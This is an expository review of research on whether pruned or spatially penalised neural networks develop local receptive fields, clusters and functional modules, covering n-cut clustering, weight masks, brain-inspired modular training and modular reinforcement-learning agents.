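Redman and colleagues reply that their network developed local masks with a preactivation kurtosis above 3. They suggest that the difference may come from how gradient descent behaves on large collections of real images. The two findings are compatible because one condition concerns pixel values and the other preactivations. But the example with infinite kurtosis shows that high preactivation kurtosis isn't enough to produce local fields. As the fields became local, preactivation kurtosis fell below 3 in Ingrosso and Goldt's synthetic experiments but rose above 3 in Redman and colleagues' experiments.

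*Iterative Magnitude Pruning Reduces Weight-Space Coupling* reports that iterative pruning makes the weights of several image networks less dependent on one another, and that having fewer parameters does not seem to explain this. The measure of dependence ignores pixel positions, so this finding alone can't explain local masks.

### What a local mask explains about a decision

The most reliable information in a first-layer mask is which pixels can't affect a unit. If a unit has no weight from a pixel, changing that pixel can't change the unit's output. A unit that keeps 31 of its 3,072 inputs is unaffected by the other 99%, whatever the image. A label such as "vertical edge detector" is less certain because it depends on someone's interpretation of the weights and of a few images that activate the unit strongly.

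Even a correct label for a unit leaves most of the network's decision unexplained. The images that most strongly activated Pellegrini and Biroli's selected units shared a local feature, such as an edge or a patch of colour, that may be unrelated to the images' category. The network could use the same edge to judge many categories, so the mask doesn't show whether the unit counts for or against any of them.

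Understanding every edge detector in the first layer would not be enough to explain why the network classified a particular photograph as a dog. The classification also depends on the later layers, above all the output layer, which Pellegrini and Biroli did not prune. When 1% of the weights remain in the three hidden layers, these layers together have about 52,000 weights. The output layer has 1,024 × 1,000, or about a million, although some of these come from units that have lost all their inputs. Most of the remaining weights are therefore in the output layer, which turns features into categories.

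Pellegrini and Biroli hope that pruning can also reveal useful architectures in fields where nobody knows what a good one looks like. The displacement count often wouldn't work there, because it requires every input to have a known position. The surviving connections between measurements in a medical record, for example, might be just as orderly, but detecting that order would require a measure based only on the connections themselves.

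## Whether pruned networks fall into clusters

One measure based only on the connections is how easily a network divides into structural modules, which are clusters of strongly connected units. If a pruned network contained such modules, and each did an identifiable job, a person could study the network one module at a time.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) measured how easily trained image classifiers divide into clusters. It replaced an earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). In both versions, pruned fully connected networks usually divided more easily than networks with the same weights randomly shuffled. The effect is often small, and it is much less clear that the clusters correspond to parts of the task.

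### From a network to a graph

Filan and colleagues represented the network as a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. Each unit, including the input pixels and the outputs, is a point, and each nonzero weight is a link whose strength is the weight's absolute value. They left out the biases and any unit that had lost all its connections. Because the graph ignores signs, a negative weight links two units as strongly as a positive weight of the same size.

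They judged a division of the graph by its normalised cut, or n-cut. For clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$ it is

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \dots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the links between cluster $i$ and everything outside it. The volume, $\text{vol}(X_i)$, adds up the strengths of all the links at each unit in the cluster, so a link between two members counts twice. A low n-cut means that the clusters are well separated. (The standard definition is half this sum.)

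In a chain of four units with outer links of strength 1 and a middle link of strength 0.1, splitting the chain in the middle cuts a strength of 0.1. Each half has a volume of 1 + 1.1 = 2.1, so the n-cut is 0.1/2.1 + 0.1/2.1, or about 0.095. If the middle link also has a strength of 1, each half has a volume of 3 and the n-cut rises to 1/3 + 1/3, or about 0.667. Separating only the first unit of this evenly linked chain would cut the same strength, but the n-cut would be 1/1 + 1/5 = 1.2. Dividing by the volume therefore favours splits into clusters of similar size over splits that separate a single unit.

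The n-cut divided by the number of clusters is the probability that a link leads out of its cluster when we pick a cluster at random and then pick one of the link ends in it, with stronger links more likely to be picked. This probability is about 5% in the chain with the weak middle link and 33% in the even chain.

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is infeasible for a network with well over a thousand units, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds a good division but not always the best one:

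1. Write the link strengths in a matrix $A$ and each unit's total link strength on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and compute the normalised Laplacian, $D^{-1}(D - A)$.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each unit, that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. When the eigenvalue is small, strongly linked units have similar numbers.
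3. Treat each unit's $k$ numbers as its coordinates, and group units that lie close together with a standard method called k-means.

In the chain, the first eigenvector gives every unit the same value, so it doesn't separate them. With the weak middle link, the second eigenvector gives the units 1, 0.91, −0.91 and −1, which puts the two pairs far apart. With four equal units and equally strong links, it gives 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, so the pairs are less distinct.

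### The comparison with shuffled weights

Any network with a few large weights and many zeros will divide into clusters to some extent, wherever the large weights are. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network and clustered the result. The shuffled copy has the same sparsity and weight values as the original, so a difference in n-cut must come from how training and pruning arranged the weights.

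In the 2020 experiments, Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a shrunken grey version of CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained ten networks without dropout and ten with it. Dropout sets randomly chosen unit outputs to zero during training, so that the network cannot rely on any one unit. After 20 passes through the training data, they pruned each network to 90% sparsity over another 20 passes (40 for CIFAR-10), using Zhu and Gupta's gradual method. They then divided each network into four clusters and compared it with 320 shuffled copies of itself.

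| Dataset | Dropout | Average n-cut | Average n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 | 98.4% |
| MNIST | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 | 97.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 | 89.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 | 42.2% |

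If the weights were arranged at random, a network would have a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffled copies about 0.3% of the time, so most of these results are not due to chance. The effects are small, though. Untrained dense networks had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45. On MNIST without dropout, the shuffled copies of the pruned network already had an n-cut of 2.04, and the trained arrangement lowered it by only another 0.04. A link in the pruned MNIST network therefore leaves its cluster 50% of the time, compared with 51% after shuffling. Even in the clearest case, Fashion-MNIST with dropout, a link leaves its cluster 43% of the time. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes the trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

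On CIFAR-10 without dropout, five of the ten networks were harder to divide than any of their own shuffled copies. Their low accuracy might be the reason, although the networks with dropout were hardly more accurate and nine of them passed the test.

Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the nonzero weights, which preserves the mask, to test whether the values of the surviving weights matter as well as their positions. These networks were easier to divide into clusters than fully shuffled ones, so pruning had removed connections in a pattern that favours clusters. The trained networks were even easier to divide, so the sizes of the remaining weights contributed too.

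The clusters depend on the network learning its training data, but apparently those data can be random. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning they were no easier to divide than their shuffled copies. With 3,000 such images and more training, networks without dropout memorised every label. All ten had lower n-cuts than all their shuffled copies, and their average of 1.88 matched that of the Fashion-MNIST networks. Clusters therefore can't show that a network has divided its task into meaningful parts. Pellegrini and Biroli's local masks, by contrast, disappeared when the labels were arbitrary.

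### What changed in 2021

The 2021 paper uses 12 clusters instead of four, with 50 shuffled copies and usually five networks for each setting. It drops the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks and adds convolutional networks and penalties on the weights. The main result held for fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Every pruned network trained with dropout or without any regularisation scored lower than all of its shuffled copies.

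Networks trained with an L1 penalty did not show this pattern. After pruning, their average n-cut on MNIST was 10.06, hardly lower than the 10.2 to 10.4 of untrained networks, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.72. An L1 penalty also removes connections, so this result counts against any general claim that removing connections produces modules.

The problem may lie partly in the measure, the n-cut. Some networks trained with an L2 penalty (ordinary weight decay) had n-cuts near zero because small groups of units were almost completely disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues thought these values reflected little about the bulk of the network, so they retrained until the n-cut was well above zero. Similar groups might also explain the very low n-cuts of the shuffled L1 networks.

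Results with 4, 7 or 10 clusters agreed with those for 12, but with two clusters, none of the 40 pruned networks was significantly easier to divide than its shuffled copies. This is probably because the best two-way division cuts between the first and second hidden layers, and shuffling weights within layers would leave such a cut unchanged. If weights had the same average size in every layer, that cut would have an n-cut of about 0.34, close to the measured values of 0.31 to 0.33.

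Pruned convolutional networks gave weaker results. None of the small ones trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST was easier to divide than all its shuffled copies, with or without penalties. A larger network trained on CIFAR-10 was reliably so only when Filan and colleagues combined pruning with dropout. But six standard ImageNet classifiers that other researchers had trained without this pruning procedure were all easier to divide than nearly all their shuffled copies, though sometimes by very little, as with ResNet-50, whose n-cut was 4.13, against 4.19 after shuffling.

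Filan and colleagues also tested whether clusters follow the structure of a task. They placed two narrowed digits side by side in one image. In one version both digits were the same, and the network had to name that digit. In the other they were usually different, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it would help to process the two halves separately. After pruning, the average n-cut was 0.11 below that of the shuffled copies in the first version and 0.72 below in the second. With clothing pictures, the two reductions were much closer, at 0.35 and 0.41. A lower n-cut would be expected if separate groups of units processed the two halves, but it doesn't establish that they did.

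Another experiment went against the idea. Filan and colleagues mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines that the network had to count. They expected different groups of units to handle the two kinds of image, which would make a network trained on the mixture easier to divide than one trained on either dataset alone. But its n-cut fell between those of the other two networks.

Researchers can also induce clusters, for example by penalizing long connections or weakening some of the initial weights. Filan and colleagues randomly assigned units to ten groups before training and weakened the initial weights between groups. After pruning, the average n-cut on MNIST was 5.75 instead of 8.88, with almost no change in accuracy. The groups may have developed different functions during training, but the task did not determine the boundaries between them.

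### Whether the clusters do different jobs

Filan and colleagues also tested whether the clusters are functional modules. They divided a pruned Fashion-MNIST network from the 2020 experiments into ten clusters and ablated the part of each cluster that lay in a single hidden layer. For comparison, they ablated 100 random sets of the same number of units from the same layer. Removing some parts lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and by more than removing any of the random sets did. Many other parts were very small or had little effect on accuracy.

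They also removed important parts in pairs. If removing the second part did no significant further damage after the first was gone, they inferred that one passed information to the other. Parts of the same cluster in different layers seemed to be related this way, as one would expect. These experiments don't show what a cluster does, and the paper offers, in its own words, "almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'".

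Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the test to more image classifiers, none of which anyone had trained to be modular. They again split clusters by layer and compared each part with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They measured:

- how much accuracy the network lost when they removed the group;
- whether the loss was much greater for some classes than for others;
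- how strongly a single artificial image, optimised for the purpose, could excite the whole group.

They then combined each measure into a score for the whole network. Random groups would score about 0.98, and a higher score means that unusually many clusters beat the random groups. These are the scores for clusters based on the weights of the whole network:

| Network and dataset | Accuracy lost | Loss concentrated on some classes | Excitement by one image |
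|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 0.49 | 1.72 |

Clusters were therefore more likely than random groups to be very important, and their units tended to respond to related features of the image. They generally did not specialise in particular classes. The VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 scored as an exception, but even there the typical cluster was less specialised than a random group. The typical cluster in that network was also less important than a random group, so the network's high score for lost accuracy came from a minority of clusters. Hod and colleagues recommend using the method to find groups that deserve closer study, since it can't identify what a group does.

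### Clusters of units and masks on weights

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) object that clustering units can miss functional modules altogether. They compare units to wires because the weights do the computing. Two computations may pass through the same unit while using different weights.

The method freezes the weights of a trained network and then trains an on/off gate for each weight, much like the gates used in pruning, on one part of the task. A penalty closes the gates that this part does not need, and the weights that remain are the module for it. Inverting this mask of gates removes exactly those weights, so one can test what the network can still do without them.

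In one experiment by Csordás and colleagues, a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers, using different inputs and outputs for each pair. The network in effect learned addition twice, although it could have used the same weights for both pairs. The two masks had few weights in common. When the researchers removed all the weights that a feedforward network needed for the first pair, its accuracy on that pair fell from 100% to 20%, while its accuracy on the second pair was still 94%.

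When a network had to add or multiply through the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between. Whether two operations shared weights depended more on whether they shared inputs and outputs than on whether they were the same operation. This is discouraging for anyone trying to interpret a network, because even if the modules are separate, understanding one adder would not reveal that another part of the network also adds, and the reader would have to work that out again.

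Csordás and colleagues also used the masks to find specialisation that did not appear in the clusters of Hod and colleagues. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 had some weights that they needed for only one class. Removing these weights sharply reduced accuracy on that class and hardly affected the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to classify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background. Class-specific weights can coexist with clusters of units that serve many classes, because one unit can have both class-specific and shared weights.

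A trained mask is not conclusive evidence either. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* cites work showing that even untrained random networks contain subnetworks that classify images well, so a mask could pick out weights that can do a task but that the full network doesn't rely on. Removing the weights, as Csordás and colleagues did, is a better test than showing that they work alone. Training a mask also requires someone to name the subtask in advance, whereas clustering can suggest groups nobody had thought of.

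### Similar inputs or similar effects

Even after the right units are identified, whether two of them have the same function depends on how function is defined. Suppose two units respond to the same stroke in a handwritten digit, but one affects only the output for 7 and the other only the output for 1. They have the same function if the term refers to what a unit responds to, but not if it refers to which outputs the unit affects.

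Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call these upstream and downstream similarity. They compared the two in 249 small, unpruned MNIST networks trained with different amounts of weight decay, L1 penalty or dropout. Upstream measures included how closely two units' outputs varied together across images. Downstream measures included how similarly changes in two units affected the network's outputs. For each measure, they found the division of each layer that best grouped similar units together and kept dissimilar ones apart.

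Different upstream measures generally gave similar clusters, and so did different downstream measures, but upstream and downstream clusters had little in common. Training reduced this disagreement only slightly. "Functional module" therefore has no single meaning, and even if a cluster's units respond to related features, they may not affect the output in related ways.

Dropout made Lange and colleagues' networks much more modular but hardly changed the number of clusters. They had expected it to make the networks less modular by spreading each function over many units. Their explanation is that the units within each cluster had become near-copies of one another, perhaps because a copy can take over when dropout switches a unit off. Filan and colleagues had found the same effect in the weights, and redundancy may be the reason there too. Near-copies would also do well on Hod and colleagues'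 test with a single image, since whatever activates one copy activates the rest. A group of near-copies isn't a module in the engineering sense, though it is easier to understand than a group of unrelated units.

Béna and Goodman, in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, found that structural modularity does not generally guarantee functional specialisation, except at extreme levels. The pruned networks of Filan and colleagues were far from extremely modular, as measured by the n-cut.

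### Whether different random starts lead to the same structure

If pruning revealed a structure that the task requires, networks with different initial weights should end up alike. The evidence from the n-cuts is mixed. The ten pruned MNIST networks without dropout had similar n-cuts, but on CIFAR-10 one network was easier to divide than all its shuffled copies, and five were harder to divide than all of theirs.

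*Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks* (Zahn, Daniel and Kutz, 2025) looked at much smaller structures in 350 networks that control a simulated hawkmoth. Each network takes the insect's initial state and a target, and predicts the forces needed to fly there. The networks had the same design, with hidden layers of 400, 400, 400 and 16 units, but different random initial weights. Zahn and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained, up to 98% sparsity.

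They then counted small patterns of connections in each network, such as two units feeding a third (converging), one unit feeding two others (diverging), or three units in a row (a chain). They compared each pattern's count with its average in 1,000 random networks with the same number of units and connections in every layer, and divided the difference by the standard deviation among the random networks to get a Z-score. A pattern that is unusually common or rare is called a motif.

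At 98% sparsity, the count of every pattern differed from its random count by about ten or more standard deviations on average, in a consistent direction across the 350 networks. Chains were rarer than in random networks, while the converging and diverging patterns were more common, as were two four-unit patterns that combine them. Most of these differences appeared early and grew as pruning continued, although some levelled off. Zahn and colleagues conclude that networks with different random starts converge on similar patterns of connection.

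The agreement could simply result from connections being unevenly spread among units. A unit with $n$ inputs has $n(n-1)/2$ converging pairs, so two units with five inputs each have 20 pairs in total, while a unit with nine inputs and a unit with one have 36. Any pruning rule that leaves connections unevenly spread will therefore produce many converging patterns, and Pellegrini and Biroli saw such unevenness in their image classifiers. The random networks matched the number of connections in each layer but not at each unit, so the comparison can't separate a preference for particular patterns from the effect of a few well-connected units.

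All 350 networks had the same architecture, task and pruning rule, so it is uncertain which of these produced their shared motif profile. Zahn and colleagues suggest comparing pruning rules and leave the link between motifs and function to later work. Two networks can have the same number of every motif while their units do quite different things, so an explanation of one of the 350 networks may not apply to another.

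## Networks that pay for long connections

Pruned image classifiers were only weakly clustered, and most of the clusters had no clear function. Some researchers therefore encourage clusters directly. They give every unit a position in space and penalize long connections more than short ones, so that units that work together end up close together.

Units in an ordinary fully connected network have no positions, so the connections between them have no lengths. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes neither the network's outputs nor an L1 penalty on its weights. In a brain, a longer nerve fibre takes up more space, uses more energy and delays the signal more. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, conjectured that this difference explains why brains are so much more modular than artificial networks. They added a penalty on connection length to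 ordinary training and called the method brain-inspired modular training, or BIMT.

### The cost of length

BIMT arranges the units of each layer at equal intervals along a row and stacks the rows. The length $d$ of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two units plus the vertical distance $y_*$ between their rows. The loss is

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\Big(\sum d\,|w| + y_* \sum |b|\Big)$$

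Here $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary loss on the task, the first sum covers every weight $w$, the second covers every bias $b$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Before multiplication by $\lambda$, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the penalty if its connection has length 1, and 0.5 × 4 = 2 if it has length 4. The penalty pulls the longer connection towards zero four times as hard, so that connection needs a gradient from the data at least four times as strong to survive. If the rows had no width, all connections would have the same length and the penalty would be an ordinary L1 penalty.

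### Why units have to swap places

Gradient descent can shrink the weight of a long connection, but it can't shorten the connection by moving a unit. Suppose two inputs sit at horizontal positions 0 and 3, and two hidden units sit one row above them at the same positions. Each hidden unit has a weight of 0.5 from the input on the opposite side. Both connections have a length of 3 + 1 = 4, so their total penalty, weight times length, is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. If the hidden units swap positions, both lengths fall to 1 and the total penalty falls to 1, but the network still computes the same function.

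Gradient descent would have to swap two units in small steps, building up a copy of each unit's connections at the other's position while dismantling the originals. The networks in between could easily have a higher loss than the original network. Liu and colleagues found that training without swaps can get stuck with long connections for this reason.

Trying every arrangement of the units would take far too long, so BIMT tries a limited number of swaps every 200 training steps:

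1. Score each unit by the sum of the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights.
2. Select the units with the highest scores in each layer, for example the top six.
3. Exchange each selected unit with whichever unit in its layer lowers the total cost most, if any exchange lowers it.

Inputs and outputs can swap places too, unless their order matters, as it does for the pixels of an image.

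### A task with two products

Liu and colleagues first compared training methods on a task with four inputs and two outputs:

$$y_1 = x_1x_4 + x_2x_3, \qquad y_2 = x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$$

Both outputs depend on the same two products, $x_1x_4$ and $x_2x_3$. If $x_1 = 0.5$, $x_4 = 0.8$, $x_2 = 0.5$ and $x_3 = 0.2$, the products are 0.4 and 0.1, and the outputs are 0.5 and 0.3. A tidy network would compute each product in a separate group of units, then add the products for one output and subtract them for the other.

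A single unit can't multiply two inputs, because it only applies a fixed function to a weighted sum. Several units together can approximate a product, for example through the identity $x_1x_4 = \tfrac14\big[(x_1+x_4)^2 - (x_1-x_4)^2\big]$, which needs only sums and squares. The units for $x_1x_4$ need connections from both inputs, which sit at opposite ends of the row if the inputs are in numerical order. Swapping can bring these two inputs together.

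Liu and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers in five ways. Plain training left it dense. An L1 penalty alone made it fairly sparse but did not separate it into modules. Combining the L1 penalty with either the length cost or swapping made the drawing of the network reasonably easy to read. Using all three gave the simplest drawing, with two parallel modules clearly visible. This full method's test loss was slightly higher than that of plain training but lower than that of L1 alone.

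Liu and colleagues judged these networks mostly by eye. Their drawings show every weight as a line whose thickness depends on the weight's size, so many connections that seem to be missing are just too thin to see. They also removed the smallest weights and biases at a range of cut-offs and measured the test loss. With or without swapping, L1 with the length penalty did best, ahead of L1 alone. On this task, the length penalty therefore seems to produce the gain in sparsity, while swapping mainly makes the structure easier to see.

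### Larger tasks and their costs

BIMT also recovered known structure in other formulas. When one output depended only on $x_2$ and $x_4$ and the other only on $x_1$ and $x_3$, the network split into two independent parts. When the three outputs were $x_1^2$, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$, one layer kept only three active units, one for each square. For $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2 + (x_3-x_4)^2}$, one layer kept a single active unit, whose output closely followed the quantity under the root. These are strong results because the right decomposition was known in advance, so the modules could be checked against it.

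Harder tasks gave less tidy explanations. In one, the network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. It developed three parallel modules, and Liu and colleagues compared their cooperation to a majority vote. But removing one module cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the module. If each module could find the answer alone, the remaining two would still have given the right answer. The modules more likely supply partial evidence that the network adds up, in which case a reader would need to understand all three together.

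The layout of this network also depended heavily on chance. Changing the initial weights by random amounts of around a millionth altered many of the final connections, although the modules mostly stayed in the same positions. The number of modules varied between random starts and was usually odd.

Another network learned to combine permutations of four objects. Only nine of the units that encode each permutation stayed active, which matches the nine entries of the 3 × 3 matrices that mathematicians use to represent these permutations. One unit gave +1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. The matching count of nine is suggestive, but Liu and colleagues could not linearly transform the matrices into the learned values, so the network had not simply learned those matrices.

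They also applied BIMT to a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. They first removed a standard component that rescales activations, because it conflicts with sparsity. The transformer had to infer the slope of a line from one example and apply it to a new input. It was easy to see which units were active, but the slope was spread nonlinearly over several units.

The paper describes the cost in performance as absent or modest:

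| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Sums of shared squares | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Square root of a sum | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Slope from one example | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Two interlocking crescents, remainders, permutations | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

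The loss for the square root rose about elevenfold but stayed small. Every experiment ran on a laptop processor in at most two hours, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method works for larger problems.

### Recurrent networks and cognitive tasks

A recurrent network feeds the outputs of its hidden units back into those units at the next time step, so it can remember earlier inputs. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) placed the 400 hidden units of a recurrent network on a 20 by 20 grid and trained it with BIMT on 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks share subtasks, so units could specialise in a subtask and serve several tasks.

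After training, about 100 units mattered. Liu, Khona and colleagues grouped these units by how much their activity varied in each task, then checked whether each group occupied its own area of the grid. They counted the units with no group member among their eight neighbours, and measured the groups' average spatial size. With BIMT, both numbers were far lower than when they shuffled the positions of the important units. With an L1 penalty or no penalty, the networks were similar to their shuffled versions.

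This comparison shows that penalizing connection length makes functional groups visible on a map. It can't show that an L1 penalty fails to produce modules. Positions have no effect on an L1 network, so its units would be scattered over the grid even if their connections formed completely separate groups.

The extra order had little downside. For a given level of error, BIMT needed fewer active units and less wiring than L1 did. The two methods had similar trade-offs when the units were in a line instead of on a grid, or when the network had to learn 84 harder tasks.

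Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, used a related penalty to explain why brains have the structure they do. They hold each unit at a fixed point in a three-dimensional box, and multiply each weight by two factors before adding it to the loss. The first is the distance between the two units. The second is their communicability, which measures how easily signals pass between them along all possible routes through the network:

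$$\ell = \ell_{\text{task}} + \gamma \sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}|\, D_{ij}\, C_{ij}, \qquad C = e^{S^{-1/2} W S^{-1/2}}$$

$W$ contains the weights, $D$ the distances, $C$ the communicabilities, and $S$ each unit's total connection strength. The exponential adds up routes of every length and gives longer ones less influence.

The networks learned a simple navigation task. They received the location of a goal in one corner of a 3 by 3 grid and, after a delay, selected which of two moves led closer to it. The trained networks were modular and "small-world", meaning that neighbouring units were densely connected but only a few steps separated any two units. Units with similar functions lay close together. However, the units also had mixed selectivity, meaning that a single unit responded to a combination of things, such as the goal and the available moves. A network can therefore have clear modules even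 when its individual units are hard to label with a single function.

### Modules that steer an agent

The most direct test of what such modules do comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained agents in three small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach the correct key out of two. In the others, one two-dimensional and one three-dimensional, it had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. The network that chose the agent's actions had two hidden layers of 32 units.

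Soligo and colleagues kept BIMT's swaps but changed the penalty on each weight to

$$\log\big((d - 0.95)\,|w| + 1\big)$$

Lengths ranged from 1, for units directly above one another, to about 1.41. Subtracting 0.95 leaves factors between 0.05 and 0.46, so the factor for the longest connections is about nine times the factor for the shortest. The logarithm makes the penalty lower for a few large weights than for many small ones with the same total. If the factor were 1, two weights of 1 would have a combined penalty of 2 × log 2 = 1.39, while a single weight of 2 would have a penalty of log 3 = 1.10. An L1 penalty would be the same in both cases.

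They phased in the penalty after a fifth of training, later pruned the smallest weights, and finished training without the penalty. With stronger penalties, the networks separated into modules, each connecting an object's coordinates along one axis to the moves along that axis. In the key world, the modules for the two axes still shared one input, the identity of the target key, because the agent can't solve the task without it.

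To find the modules automatically, they started from the Louvain algorithm, which looks for a grouping with high modularity $Q$:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

$A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between units $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total strength of unit $i$'s links, and $m$ is the total strength of all links. The last factor is 1 if the two units are in the same group and 0 otherwise. $Q$ is the share of link strength inside groups minus the share expected if the links were placed at random. If a chain of four units has outer links of strength 1, splitting it in the middle gives a $Q$ of 0.45 when the middle link has a strength of 0.1, and 0.17 when it has a strength of 1.

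The standard algorithm often split modules, because a layered network has links only between neighbouring layers. Soligo and colleagues therefore merged adjacent groups whenever this raised the sum of two scores. The first was isolation, the share of a group's link strength that stays inside it, and the second was how well the grouping matched another one based on which units were active together. Merging raised isolation by 16.8% and the match by 33.7%. Since the algorithm chooses merges to raise these scores, the gains are weak evidence that it finds the right modules.

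The interventions are better evidence. Soligo and colleagues set all the parameters in one module to −50, which in effect disables it, and watched the agent for 10,000 episodes. In a three-dimensional network, this cut forward and backward moves by 83%. In one of the key networks, it cut up and down moves by 95%. In another, trained with a weaker penalty, disabling one module cut up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42%.

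In the obstacle worlds, disabling a module made the agent succeed less often but did not raise the proportion of actions that ended in failure, so the remaining module apparently still produced sensible actions. Reversing the sign of every parameter in a module did more harm because the agent then moved the wrong way. In the three-dimensional example, this lowered the average return, which in these tasks is the success rate, by 73%, compared with 36% for disabling a module.

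Someone who knows which of these modules is disabled can predict which moves the agent will stop making, a test that the clusters of Filan and colleagues did not pass. The tasks made this easier, though, because the network's inputs were already separated by axis and its outputs by direction. An agent that saw only pixels would have to learn the axes.

The loss in performance depended on the task. When modules first appeared, the average return had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle worlds but by only 0.8% in the key world. Training took 17% longer, but the final networks had fewer parameters, by about 90% or more.

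The same method revealed a flaw in an agent that played the video game Pong. Its network formed only one module, since the paddle moves along a single axis, but the drawing showed a strong connection from the opponent's position. The opponent always followed the ball, so the agent had learned to rely on the opponent's position and would have been vulnerable to an opponent that played differently. Soligo and colleagues removed that input and retrained the agent with only a small loss in performance.

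### Whether sparsity alone produces the modules

A length cost also removes connections, and a network with few connections can split into separate pieces regardless of where its units are placed. The modules might therefore come from sparsity alone. Testing this requires comparing a length cost with a plain L1 penalty that leaves the network about equally sparse or equally good at its task.

Soligo and colleagues came close to this. They trained agents with and without the length cost and swapping, at a range of penalty strengths, and compared networks with similar returns. Length costs and swapping both made modules more isolated, but the advantage shrank as the penalty grew. They suggest that a strong enough push towards sparsity isolates pathways regardless of distance, which partly supports the objection. But the length cost, unlike swapping, also improved the match between groups of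 connected units and groups of units that were active together, and this advantage grew with the penalty.

In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of penalty in recurrent networks trained on the navigation task: the spatial penalty of Achterberg and colleagues, which discourages long connections, and a plain L1 penalty. They also trained spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses as neurons do, to recognise spoken digits. Modularity rose during training in both kinds of network under both penalties, so sparsity alone produced some modularity, but it rose further with the spatial penalty.

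They argue that the spatial penalty also produces a special kind of module. Their evidence is the entropy of the weights, which is low when a few connections hold most of the total weight. Ignoring a scaling factor, four equal weights have an entropy of 2 bits, while one weight with 97% of the total and three with 1% each have about 0.24 bits. Among networks with the spatial penalty, the more modular ones had lower entropy, whereas modular L1 networks had high entropy.

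Sheeran and colleagues call the low-entropy connections readily interpretable because short connections tend to be stronger. In their example network, however, the correlation between a connection's length and its share of the weight weakened from −0.43 midway through training to −0.28 at the end. At that point, a linear fit to length would explain only about 8% of the variation in weight share. Even a perfect fit would explain why a connection is there but not what it does.

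Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, let the units of a spiking network move during training. A pulse took longer to travel between distant units, so a long connection could be useful even though it was penalized. They divided each distance by the average distance to keep the overall penalty comparable to plain L1. Modularity rose steadily as the length penalty grew stronger, whereas with plain L1 it peaked before the strongest penalty they tried.

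The peak may not mean much, because at the strongest setting the networks with plain L1 no longer used their recurrent connections, and removing them all left accuracy unchanged. Plain L1 also gave higher clustering, which measures how often two units connected to a third are connected to each other. So whether a length penalty makes a network more "clustered" depends on whether one counts separate groups or triangles of connected units. Mészáros and colleagues found that units for similar sound frequencies ended up near each other, but they say the groups' exact roles remain unclear.

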